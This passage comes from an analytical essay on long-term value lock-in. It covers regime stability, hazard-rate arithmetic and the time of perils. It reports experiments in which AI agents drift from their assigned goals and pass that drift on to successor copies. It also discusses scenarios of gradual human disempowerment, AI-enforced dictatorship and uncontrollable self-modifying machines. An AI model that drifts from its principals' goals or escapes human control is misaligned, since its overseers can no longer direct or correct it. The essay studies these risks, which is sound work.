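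The reply was that a careful civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different AI systems review it. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument. A majority will fall for it about once in 1,100 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies that share the same flaw. Voting therefore removes random drift much better than it removes shared errors, and copies of one stored mind are probably more alike than any panel of human judges.

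Over long horizons, even rare errors add up. Suppose an institution meets ten new questions of interpretation per century, and any wrong answer could permanently change its values. To have a 90% chance of keeping them for a million years, it would need an error rate of no more than about one in a million per question. The paper's side of the exchange conceded that how reliably civilisations can go on thinking about their values remains an open question. An institution could face fewer questions if it banned philosophy, but the reader pointed out that technological progress often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use a new technology safely.

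### Goals that shift with experience

Present-day AI agents provide some evidence on drift, though over minutes or hours rather than millennia. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the models to maximise profit, while a stream of messages pressed the models to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal, while the newer ones barely did.

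The newer models then took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from its goal. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the settings tested. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal midway, and some models kept pursuing the old one.

These experiments were small and used models from 2024 and 2025, whose goals came from written instructions rather than from training. We can't infer from them how AGI would behave over a million years. But they reveal a weakness in the plan to reset systems, because a fresh copy that reads a drifted system's records might pick up the drift. An institution would have to control what its fresh copies read. The 2023 paper partly anticipates this by suggesting different briefings for different copies.

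*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, so a supervisor who checks them one by one could miss it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats a shift in an agent's objective as a separate failure from a loss of accuracy, and lists the compression of the agent's working memory as one cause. An agent could therefore remain highly competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

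The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. He argues that nations, cities and firms can in principle live forever, yet their values change a lot, and that software "rots" even though it doesn't age. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on immortality alone, but a weaker one if an institution also resets, tests and supervises its systems. Much old software also stops working because the systems around it have changed, which would be less of a problem in a world without progress.

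### Whether reflection makes values converge

Different institutions might also end up with the same values if they thought for long enough. This could happen if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion (moral realism) and careful thinkers tend to discover them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that, in this case, people could stabilise many different value systems only in institutions that refuse to keep doing philosophy.

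If an institution would converge on the same values whoever founded it, those values might still last a trillion years, but they wouldn't be path-dependent. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think that if there are no moral facts, people with different starting points are unlikely to converge on the specific values that a very good future requires. Even if reflection does lead to one answer, early events could still determine whether anyone with power reflects at all.

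### Competition and Karnofsky's doubt

The 2023 argument assumes a dominant institution, which may never exist. Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. One power could take over and impose its own values, or competition among many powers could favour whichever values are best at surviving and spreading. He thinks a takeover would need a sudden leap in AI capability, which he doubts will happen. He also expects that even a power that dominated the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

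Forethought's paper offers a partial reply. If people can align AI systems with any goal, systems with quite different goals could be equally good at fighting and growing, because both help achieve almost any goal. Competition among these systems would then favour particular values much less than competition among humans does.

Stability might not put an institution at a large disadvantage against its competitors, because it would need to keep 25 copies of only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. If these make up 1% of its data, the extra copies raise its total storage needs by just 24%, whereas keeping 25 copies of everything would leave only 4% of its storage for new information. Random errors could also split a civilisation into factions that a united enemy could conquer, so even a civilisation that doesn't care about preserving its values may have good reason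 to prevent such errors.

Competition is also Holden Karnofsky's main worry about lock-in in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). He had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in human history, partly because advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He called lock-in a weak point of that argument. He thought technology could remove many past sources of change, such as ageing and natural disasters, but was less sure that it could stop societies from attacking one another.

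Karnofsky therefore distinguished three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they like. Competition might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, an outcome that is predictable in an important way even though no one chose it. Or the world might stay truly open, perhaps because people took steps to keep it that way. He argued that if all three are possible and this century decides between them, the century is extremely important even if the world stays open. By the 2023 definition, a permanent guarantee of openness would be a kind of lock-in, since it would rule out the other two futures.

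Karnofsky said he was "far from confident" in this reasoning. He wrote about a year before Forethought's paper first appeared online in October 2022, and had only informal notes by Riedel to rely on. The paper makes a much more thorough case for stability inside a dominant institution. It covers competition less thoroughly, because it mostly assumes that competition isn't a problem. Karnofsky also thought that most of his larger case holds without lock-in, because a transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different would matter enormously even if the next billion years remained unpredictable.

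### Other routes to persistence

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, calls it contentious that society is malleable now and that history tends to go from malleable to rigid. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill describes several technologies that could make society rigid, some of which don't require a single dominant institution.

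Immortality would let today's powerful people stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Hanson's objection applies here, since a person who lives for a million years may change their mind, and so may the copies.

People could also design their successors. Most future beings may be AI systems whose preferences someone chooses. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely support the regime, so it would not need to monitor them. Democracies could accidentally create a similar problem. If moral progress depends partly on new generations seeing things differently, a society that gives every new mind its current morals might stop improving.

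If people could extensively modify their own minds, they could make their beliefs permanent. A religious believer might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake, or a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Preferences can also be self-perpetuating, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey. These choices would affect the distant future mainly if the people who made them also kept their power.

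In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add that AI could enforce commitments that nobody can revoke. A country could bind itself to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt its own people. Rival countries could also have their military AI systems jointly uphold a treaty, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. Such a treaty could lead to lock-in without a world government.

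Defence-dominance, in which territory is much easier to hold than to conquer, would address Karnofsky's worry most directly. If it held between star systems, whoever first settled a system could keep it indefinitely, and the original division of space would shape what followed. That division could come soon after an explosion in AI capability. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

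On Earth, defensive advantages have been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a better way to attack. MacAskill suggests that this pattern could end once a civilisation has made every major invention it ever will. Until then, the original division would last only if defenders kept their advantage through each new invention.

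## Whether past rates of change apply to a world with advanced AI

No earlier order lasted, so people who extrapolate from history expect one built with AI to fall too. In October 2026, Hanson wrote on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation". Conquest ended many past regimes, and regimes also fell for other reasons. The opposing view is that AI could remove the particular causes of these past falls.

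The economist Bryan Caplan asked the same question about totalitarian regimes in a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib. The main ones did not last very long, and he asked whether that was inherent or accidental. If it was inherent, totalitarianism probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk, but if it was accidental, future dictators could learn from history and rule indefinitely.

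In Forethought's 2025 essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel to answer the argument that the world will keep changing because it always has. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot, so constant change so far doesn't imply constant change forever. That is correct, but the ball settles only because friction slows it and nobody spins the wheel again. A system that keeps being disturbed can go on moving between states, as in the models of metastability.

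MacAskill therefore also has to show that the upheaval will stop, and he gives two reasons to expect this. First, technology could give people lasting control over the future, for example by making them immortal or letting them design their successors. Second, it could reduce disruption from sources such as natural disasters and leaders' own mistakes.

### Removing some causes but not others

Forethought's 2023 paper lists four causes of instability in past states: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. The paper says that the list isn't exhaustive and that the causes overlap. It uses the list to argue that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability.

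If causes act independently, their hazard rates add up. Suppose an empire's hazard rate of 1/300 per year comes equally from the four causes, so that each contributes 1/1,200.

| Causes removed | Mean lifetime | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 years | 4% |
| One | 400 years | 8% |
| Two | 600 years | 19% |
| Three | 1,200 years | 43% |
| 99% of each of the four | 30,000 years | 97% |

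Removing three of the four causes makes the empire last only four times as long, because the fourth still limits its lifetime. Reducing every cause by 99% helps much more, but the empire still has only about 3 chances in 10^15 of lasting a million years. So AI could make a thousand-year regime likely by greatly reducing every known cause, but a million-year regime would require almost perfect protection against all causes, including any that nobody has listed.

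### Foreign intervention

Foreign powers have often destroyed states directly. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also change a state without invading. While Japan was isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet visited in 1853. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

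A world government would remove all of these pressures. The 2023 paper points out that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence from history is weak evidence about the future. But AGI wouldn't automatically create one. If several powers had AGI, each could still attack or outperform the others. MacAskill notes that a single country could use AI to keep its own values from changing, but they would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power.

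Caplan thinks foreign rivals also make it harder for a totalitarian state to find reliable successors. To avoid falling behind, the state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, which may demoralise them. AI could ease this dilemma even without a world government, since a regime could have AI systems study foreign science while its future leaders stayed at home.

### Ageing and succession

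Caplan calls succession "the key to longevity" for totalitarian regimes. In another post on Econlib, he argued that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so reform is unlikely until the founding generation dies. In his view, the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted Communists such as Gorbachev took over. He wrote on Econlib (2010) that Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

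Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a very different conclusion from data on political leaders. He described the work in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2018. To estimate how long authoritarian rulers would stay in power if they didn't age, Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises or lowers a hazard rate. The rulers stayed in power for about 12 years on average, and he estimated that ending ageing would add only four.

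Sandberg said that few dictators die at home in bed. Most are brought down by the powerful people around them. Their risk of being overthrown is high at first, declines as they eliminate rivals, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Ending ageing could encourage coups, because a dictator's deputies could no longer count on him dying of old age.

Forethought's 2023 paper described Sandberg's results as forthcoming, but he doesn't seem to have published them since. The four-year figure is therefore hard to check, and relying on it heavily would be unwise.

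According to the interview's introduction, Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his actual death. That implies an annual risk of losing power of about 1 in 290, close to an ordinary empire's annual risk of ending. If Stalin had instead faced a constant annual risk that gave a mean rule of 16 years, as Sandberg's averages suggest, his chance of still ruling in 2018 would have been about 2%. Stalin wasn't an average dictator, since he had already ruled for decades and killed most of his rivals, but Caplan's figure requires his annual risk to have been about one-eighteenth of the average.

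An average tenure can also hide the few very long ones, which matter most. Suppose that 98% of ageless dictators would last 16 years on average, and the other 2% would last 1,000. One dictatorship would go through about 50 rulers, or 800 years, before getting a durable one. But *When Dictators Die* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2016) counted 55 dictators in the world, and across that many dictatorships a durable ruler would appear about once every 15 years. Sandberg's result is reassuring about a typical dictator over a few decades, but much less so about the most secure dictator over centuries.

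Sandberg estimated how long a ruler keeps power, while Caplan is mainly concerned with how long a regime keeps its ideology. An ideology can outlast a ruler, as when a general overthrows a dictator but continues his policies.

*When Dictators Die* found that a dictator's death in office usually leaves the regime in place. A university press release about it, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), explains that a dictator who stays in power until he dies naturally has usually kept his followers' loyalty. Those followers then have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges. Weaker dictators tend to lose power before they can die in office, so the finding doesn't show that deaths make regimes stable.

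It doesn't refute Caplan either. The Soviet Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin's death, but the regime killed far fewer people. China's Communist Party also kept power after Mao's death, but it let people resume relatively normal lives and began to introduce markets. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power, but he accepts that these successions brought more reform-minded leaders. On the available evidence, ending ageing might do little to keep dictators in power, but it might greatly help preserve the beliefs of those who do stay.

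Ageing may also matter more now than it did in much of the historical data. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Older rulers are more likely to die or become too ill to govern, so a model fitted mostly to younger rulers could underestimate the effect of ending ageing.

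### New technology

New technology has changed values by favouring some groups over others. The 2023 paper gives the example of agriculture, which led people to live in larger groups, favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Technology can also change which ideas spread. The printing press, for instance, helped spread Protestantism.

Such changes would stop at technological maturity, the point at which a society has made every major invention. The paper argues that a dominant institution could be safe before then, because no invention is likely to let a powerless group defeat it. That seems reasonable for an institution with loyal AI systems and overwhelming military power, but the argument doesn't apply to an ordinary government whose rivals have the same technology.

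### Internal rebellion

Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or refuse to stop them, which couldn't happen if loyal AI systems had replaced those forces. Others succeed even though the regime's supporters resist, which would be implausible if the regime were far more powerful than its population.

If Sandberg is right that most dictators are overthrown by their own associates, replacing those associates with AI systems would do more to keep a dictator in power than ending ageing. But the AI systems could all fail at once, whereas human officers have different friends, ambitions and fears, so some may stay loyal when others rebel.

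Removing the need for human support would also remove a reason to treat people well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have reliably served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to help its citizens prosper.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that humans could lose control without any rebellion or coordinated AI takeover. Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI, since those that refused would fall behind. Companies that gained from this could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, making the replacement harder to stop. A country could keep its constitution, borders and elections throughout, so tracking only whether the state survives would miss a loss of human influence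 that they consider effectively irreversible.

### A century of change in a decade

AI might speed up the causes of instability before it removes them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If an empire's risk of collapse comes from events such as inventions, wars and shifts of power, and all of these happen ten times as often, its hazard rate rises from 1/300 to 1/30 per year. Its chance of lasting another ten years falls from 97% to 72%, and of lasting a century from 72% to 4%.

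Whether this makes the regime less stable depends on the unit of time. The table uses human generations of 25 years and an economy that doubles about every 23 years at the old pace of 3% annual growth and every 2.3 years at the new pace.

| Mean lifetime measured in | Old pace | Ten times faster, risk follows events | Ten times faster, risk follows the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 300 | 30 | 300 |
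| Human generations | 12 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Economic doublings | 13 | 13 | 128 |

If advanced AI makes the economy double ten times as often, the effect on a regime's stability depends on what drives its risk of ending. If the risk depends on the number of events, and events speed up with the economy, the regime would last a tenth as many years on average, but through the same number of doublings. If the risk depends on calendar time, the regime would last as many years as before, but through ten times as many doublings.

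Counting events makes sense for a historian comparing how well two constitutions cope with change, but people living under those constitutions need an answer in years. At the old pace, someone who lives for 80 years has a 23% chance of seeing the regime fall. If the risk depends on the number of events rather than the number of years, that chance rises to 93% at the new pace.

History gives some evidence that risk doesn't simply follow economic growth. In an economy that grows by 0.1% a year, a 300-year empire lasts for less than half a doubling, compared with 13 at 3% growth. If each doubling carried the same risk, states should have become much shorter-lived as growth sped up. Taagepera found no change in the typical duration of large polities over five millennia. But growth was slow for nearly all of that time, so his finding is weak evidence about a sudden tenfold acceleration.

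AI would probably speed up some sources of risk more than others. It could speed up weapons research enormously, but it wouldn't make volcanoes erupt more often, and human conspirators would still need time to learn whom to trust. If half of the empire's original risk rose in proportion to the pace of events and the other half stayed fixed per calendar year, a tenfold acceleration would raise its hazard rate to about 1 in 55 per year.

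The acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose a society is 300 years from technological maturity at the old pace, and new technology is the only threat to its government, with a hazard rate of 1/300 per year. If progress and the hazard rate both increase tenfold, the society reaches maturity in 30 years, and its government still has a 37% chance of surviving until then. After that, the threat disappears. A forecaster with a 30-year horizon would call the faster world extremely unstable, while one with a 10,000-year horizon would see a brief dangerous period followed by stability.

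That calculation assumes a government copes with each invention equally well at either speed, but it may not, because elections, court cases and treaty negotiations take time. A legislature that needs five years to regulate a new weapon would face fifty years' worth of inventions before it finished. Acceleration could increase the total risk as well as bring it forward, unless AI speeds up government too.

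Fast change would also give people a motive to seek stability. Forethought's 2023 paper argues that human leaders might need far more stable institutions to keep their power, or even to survive, for the rest of their natural lives. If events happened ten times as fast, a regime would have to be about 16 times as resilient as the empire to have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years. Once the necessary enforcement and monitoring were in place, further stability might cost little, though the paper allows that its cost could rise instead. Leaders who began by securing a few decades could later extend that to centuries, so a period of rapid change could produce an unusually durable regime even if nobody set out to build one.

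### Hanson's argument that values would drift anyway

Robin Hanson argues that our descendants' values would drift far from ours even without AI. Human cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly followed technological and economic change. He expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He therefore sees much of the fear of AI as fear of a distant future that most people would dislike if they saw it clearly.

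In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson suggests that an economy of digital minds might double every few months. He thinks we should accept it if their values change roughly as much as human values would have changed without them, even if this happens much sooner.

How soon values change matters to people alive today. If cultures changed fifty times as fast, a thousand years of drift at the old rate would take only twenty years. People who would have died long before the resulting values appeared would instead live among beings who held them and who might be much more powerful. A fear of losing one's property or life within twenty years is a fear about the near future, even if those values would otherwise have taken a thousand years to develop.

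The direction of change matters too, because two sets of values could be equally far from ours and one could be much worse. Human biology makes some values, such as love for one's children, much more likely than others, and AI systems need not share that bias. Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds to drift at very different natural rates if they inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists. But similar rates wouldn't show that human and AI values would drift in similar directions.

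Even if Hanson is right about our descendants, people could reasonably worry about both kinds of drift and might want to delay large changes until they understand them better. A century's delay would take up only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so the loss would be small on that horizon. The greater danger is that a temporary restriction becomes permanent.

Hanson now worries about cultural drift. He thinks cultural norms change faster than they did centuries ago, with less variety between cultures and weaker selection against harmful norms. He partly blames this drift for falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. He estimates that a little over half a century's worth of progress at past rates remains before that halt. If so, the tenfold acceleration might never happen unless human-level AI or digital copies of human brains arrive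 before innovation stops.

*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* expresses the hope that competition among AI systems in a capitalist economy would select for cultures that survive and spread. This could fail if people protected AI systems from competition, or forced them to follow human culture out of fear. The paper therefore objects only to changes in values that competition doesn't test.

A reader asked in reply why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, since the obvious adaptation would be to exclude humans entirely. The objection is serious because a culture can survive and spread very well without being good for people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a very similar competitive process as a route to catastrophe.

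AI systems might have their own reasons to avoid drift. A reader of *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argued that if alignment is hard, the first superhuman AI would hesitate to build improved versions of itself, because it couldn't be sure they would share its goals. This could slow the acceleration, but probably only if no competitor was willing to take the risk.

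## Arguments that something will happen eventually

An event with a small but constant chance of happening each year is almost certain to happen over a long enough horizon. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per year, the event has a 50% chance of happening within 693 years and a 99% chance within about 4,600. Writers on AI have used this reasoning to predict both that society will become permanently stable and that people will lose control of AI.

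Forethought's 2023 paper argues that if society has a fixed probability of entering a stable state every year, we should expect it to end up in one over a long enough period. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligent AI to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever with no bugs, and keep it that way for a century or more while it learned and modified itself. He accepts that people could keep up for a while, but says "you cannot do it indefinitely".

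Forethought's reasoning allows for permanent human control of AI, since that would be a stable state, while Yampolskiy's rules it out. Both arguments require an unlimited time horizon and a yearly chance of the predicted event that doesn't fall too fast.

### How fast the hazard rate has to fall

Suppose that year n brings a chance hₙ of failure, which is always below one and independent of what happens in other years. The chance of surviving for ever is

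(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

The chance of surviving every year, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, is above zero only if the yearly chances of failure, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …, add up to a finite number. Since 1 − h is never more than exp(−h), the chance of survival is at most exp(−sum), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the yearly chances after some point add up to less than one. The chance of failing at some point in those later years can't exceed that total, so there is some chance of surviving them all.

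A falling hazard rate is therefore not enough. The table compares three hazard rates that all start at 0.1% per year.

| Time horizon | Constant | 1/(1,000 + t) | 1,000/(1,000 + t)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 50% | 61% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 22,000 | 9% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 years | about 1 in 10^434 | 0.1% | 37% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 37% |

In the middle case, the hazard rate halves over the first thousand years and never stops falling, but failure is still certain eventually. In the last case, the hazard rate falls with the inverse square of time, and more than a third of such societies would survive forever.

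No real time horizon is unlimited, because usable energy will eventually run out. Over a finite horizon, even a constant hazard rate can be low enough that a society will probably survive. If the chance of a society ending is 1 in 10 trillion per year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years, though the argument that it will end eventually applies to it as much as to any other society.

Forethought's paper also addresses the view that the yearly chance of entering a stable state will fall towards zero. It argues that if many stable states are reasonably likely today and later become permanently very unlikely, something about society will have stabilised by then. That seems right, but it establishes only minimal stability, since a world that had made dictatorship permanently impossible could still change in every other way.

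### Control over machines that change themselves

*Designing for perpetual control* develops Yampolskiy's comparison. A machine that keeps learning keeps modifying itself, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of possible modifications are safe for people. The essay concludes that the task resembles perpetual control more "the longer the term you solve for".

The systems theorist Forrest Landry makes a more specific argument, called substrate-needs convergence. Will Petillo summarises it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* without endorsing or rejecting it. Landry argues that no AI system can foresee all the effects of repairing, upgrading and copying itself, so some of its new parts will tend to grow and spread more than the system intended. The system will suppress many of them, as an immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but some will survive, and natural selection will favour them.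 Machines also need conditions that harm living things. Making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Landry concludes that a self-sufficient population of machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals its designers gave it.

The crucial step is the claim that a system would need more control over its parts than any system could have. Petillo says proving this is beyond the scope of his essay. One commenter assumed the proofs relied on infinite time, in which everything possible happens, and asked whether the disaster would occur before the heat death of the universe. Petillo replied that the argument assumes neither infinite time nor timescales too long to matter. *Designing for perpetual control* mentions "hundreds of years", but neither essay derives a failure rate. Without one, there is no reason to expect failure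 in five hundred years rather than five hundred million.

Another commenter pointed out that small errors need not build up, because people keep failure rates very low in many complicated systems by adding backups and operating the systems well within their limits. A defender of the argument replied that failures happen where nobody thought to look, and gave the example of the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though the company had tightened its controls after two fatal crashes. This is good evidence that the hazard rate of a complex system stays above zero, but a rate above zero is not enough for the argument. A critic in the discussion of *The Control Problem*, which presents Landry's reasoning, suggested that superhuman robustness might make failures too rare to expect "even on geological timescales".

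The comparison with perpetual motion is also imperfect, because conservation of energy rules out a machine that does work without any energy supply, while a control system can draw on outside energy to find and repair its errors. Under Forethought's formula for redundant hardware, an institution could make its yearly failure rate fall with the inverse square of its age by increasing its hardware only with the logarithm of its age, so it would use about twice as much in its millionth year as in its thousandth. The yearly failure chances would then add up to a finite number, even over unlimited time. But this works only if errors are independent, and Landry's argument concerns parts that adapt to escape detection, whose errors aren't independent.

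Landry's argument may also prove too much. As a commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* noted, humanity is a learning system that keeps changing itself too. If every such system must eventually change in a fatal way, then humans would destroy themselves even without AI. Someone who accepts that conclusion still has to show that AI would make this happen sooner.

Yampolskiy seems to expect failure soon. Fridman describes Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AGI kills everyone as 99.99% with many more nines. When Fridman asked him for the probability, Yampolskiy first asked "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman suggested a hundred years. A 99.99% chance of failure within a century would require a hazard rate of about 9% per year. At 0.1% per year, failure would still be certain eventually, but the chance within a century would be under 10%. The perpetual-motion analogy gives no reason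 to prefer one rate over the other.

Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that we can hope for safer AI but not 100% safe AI, and that this isn't safe enough when human existence is at stake. But a system with a one in a billion chance of failing each year isn't 100% safe, and most people would accept that risk.

### The time of perils

The same arithmetic applies to human extinction. The *Stern Review*, a British report on the economics of climate change, put the risk at 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving for 10,000 (first column of the table). In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Matthew Rendall finds the implied risk over a century plausible but thinks the implied chances of surviving for thousands of years are much too low.

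Many people who work on existential risk believe that it is very high now and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Ord, for example, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

His simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r. If humanity survives this century, then this century and those that follow have an expected value of v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

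f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but also that the people saved are likely to face another catastrophe sooner. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

Thorstad then makes the model more favorable to reducing risk by assuming that value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 present centuries if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. If value is instead constant and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth even less, five ninths of a present century.

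People who think the risk is high can avoid this result by arguing that the risk will soon fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will be very low. The idea is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring enormous power before learning to limit its use. Thorstad's next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value, when the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

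| Length of perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The perilous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Stern's risk of 0.1% per year is almost 10% per century, far too high for any of these columns. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for one weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive, while the second might do better to enjoy the time left.

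The hypothesis doesn't require humanity to survive forever. Even if extinction risk stayed at 0.01% per century, humanity would eventually die out, but only after about a million years on average.

### Why the risk might fall

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a large fall in risk. If new technology made the present dangerous, later technology could make the future even more dangerous. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks this would reduce risk too little. Political unity, for instance, would lead governments to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so their governments would be caring about at most 20 times as many people as before.

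Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but natural disasters make up only a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk this century. Engineered diseases or hostile AI could also reach people on Mars. Settling other star systems might protect people better because of the distances between them, but Thorstad expects this to take many millennia, which would make the perilous period too long for the argument to work.

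Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions the risk then falls exponentially towards zero, fast enough that its sum over all future centuries is finite. For example, a risk of 20% per century that halved every century would leave a 65% chance of surviving for ever. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the risk comes from technology, and that it assumes societies spend the best possible amount on safety. A commenter on his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) suspected that the model's main conclusion depends on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly. If so, the model mostly assumes the fall in risk that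 it is supposed to explain.

Carl Shulman is more optimistic and thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils* quotes his reply to *The discount rate is not zero*, a post that called a fall to zero "not realistic". He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, local production to help economies recover from disruption, and aligned AI to block hostile AI. He also thinks AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Like Forethought, he argues from "eventually", saying that the world will probably keep "bouncing around" until it reaches a stable situation. That part of his case works only if extinction doesn't come first.

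Several of these reasons depend on AI, which Thorstad mostly sets aside. He says in a footnote that the idea of AI ending the perilous period raises too many questions for one paper. That is understandable, but his paper leaves out what may be the most important argument for a large fall in risk.

Rendall objects to treating every danger as a risk that recurs each year. Nuclear war could happen in any year as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI might be a transition that people either survive or don't, with much less danger afterwards. Such an AI may even be impossible to build, in which case it would never have posed a danger.

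He also points out that nobody knows the true extinction rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure of 0.1% per year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 18%, compared with 1 in 22,000 if the rate is known to be 0.1%. Over 100,000 years, the chance falls to about 1 in 44,000. Uncertainty about which constant rate is correct therefore only delays the fall in the chance of survival towards zero. Indefinite survival is possible only if there is some chance that the rate falls fast enough over time.

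Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said it was a subjective judgement. The difference matters. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 5% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries and otherwise stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about eight centuries, 80 times as much as in Thorstad's simplest model. If the chance of that fall is 0.5%, the same cut is worth about 0.9 centuries. Thorstad's argument shows that the value of reducing risk depends mainly on how likely a large fall in risk is, but not that such a fall is too unlikely to matter.

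### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could start with a high hazard rate and lower it while in power. In Forethought's 2025 essay, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for ten years. During that time, they make it very likely that they can keep power for another 20. They use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this works, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

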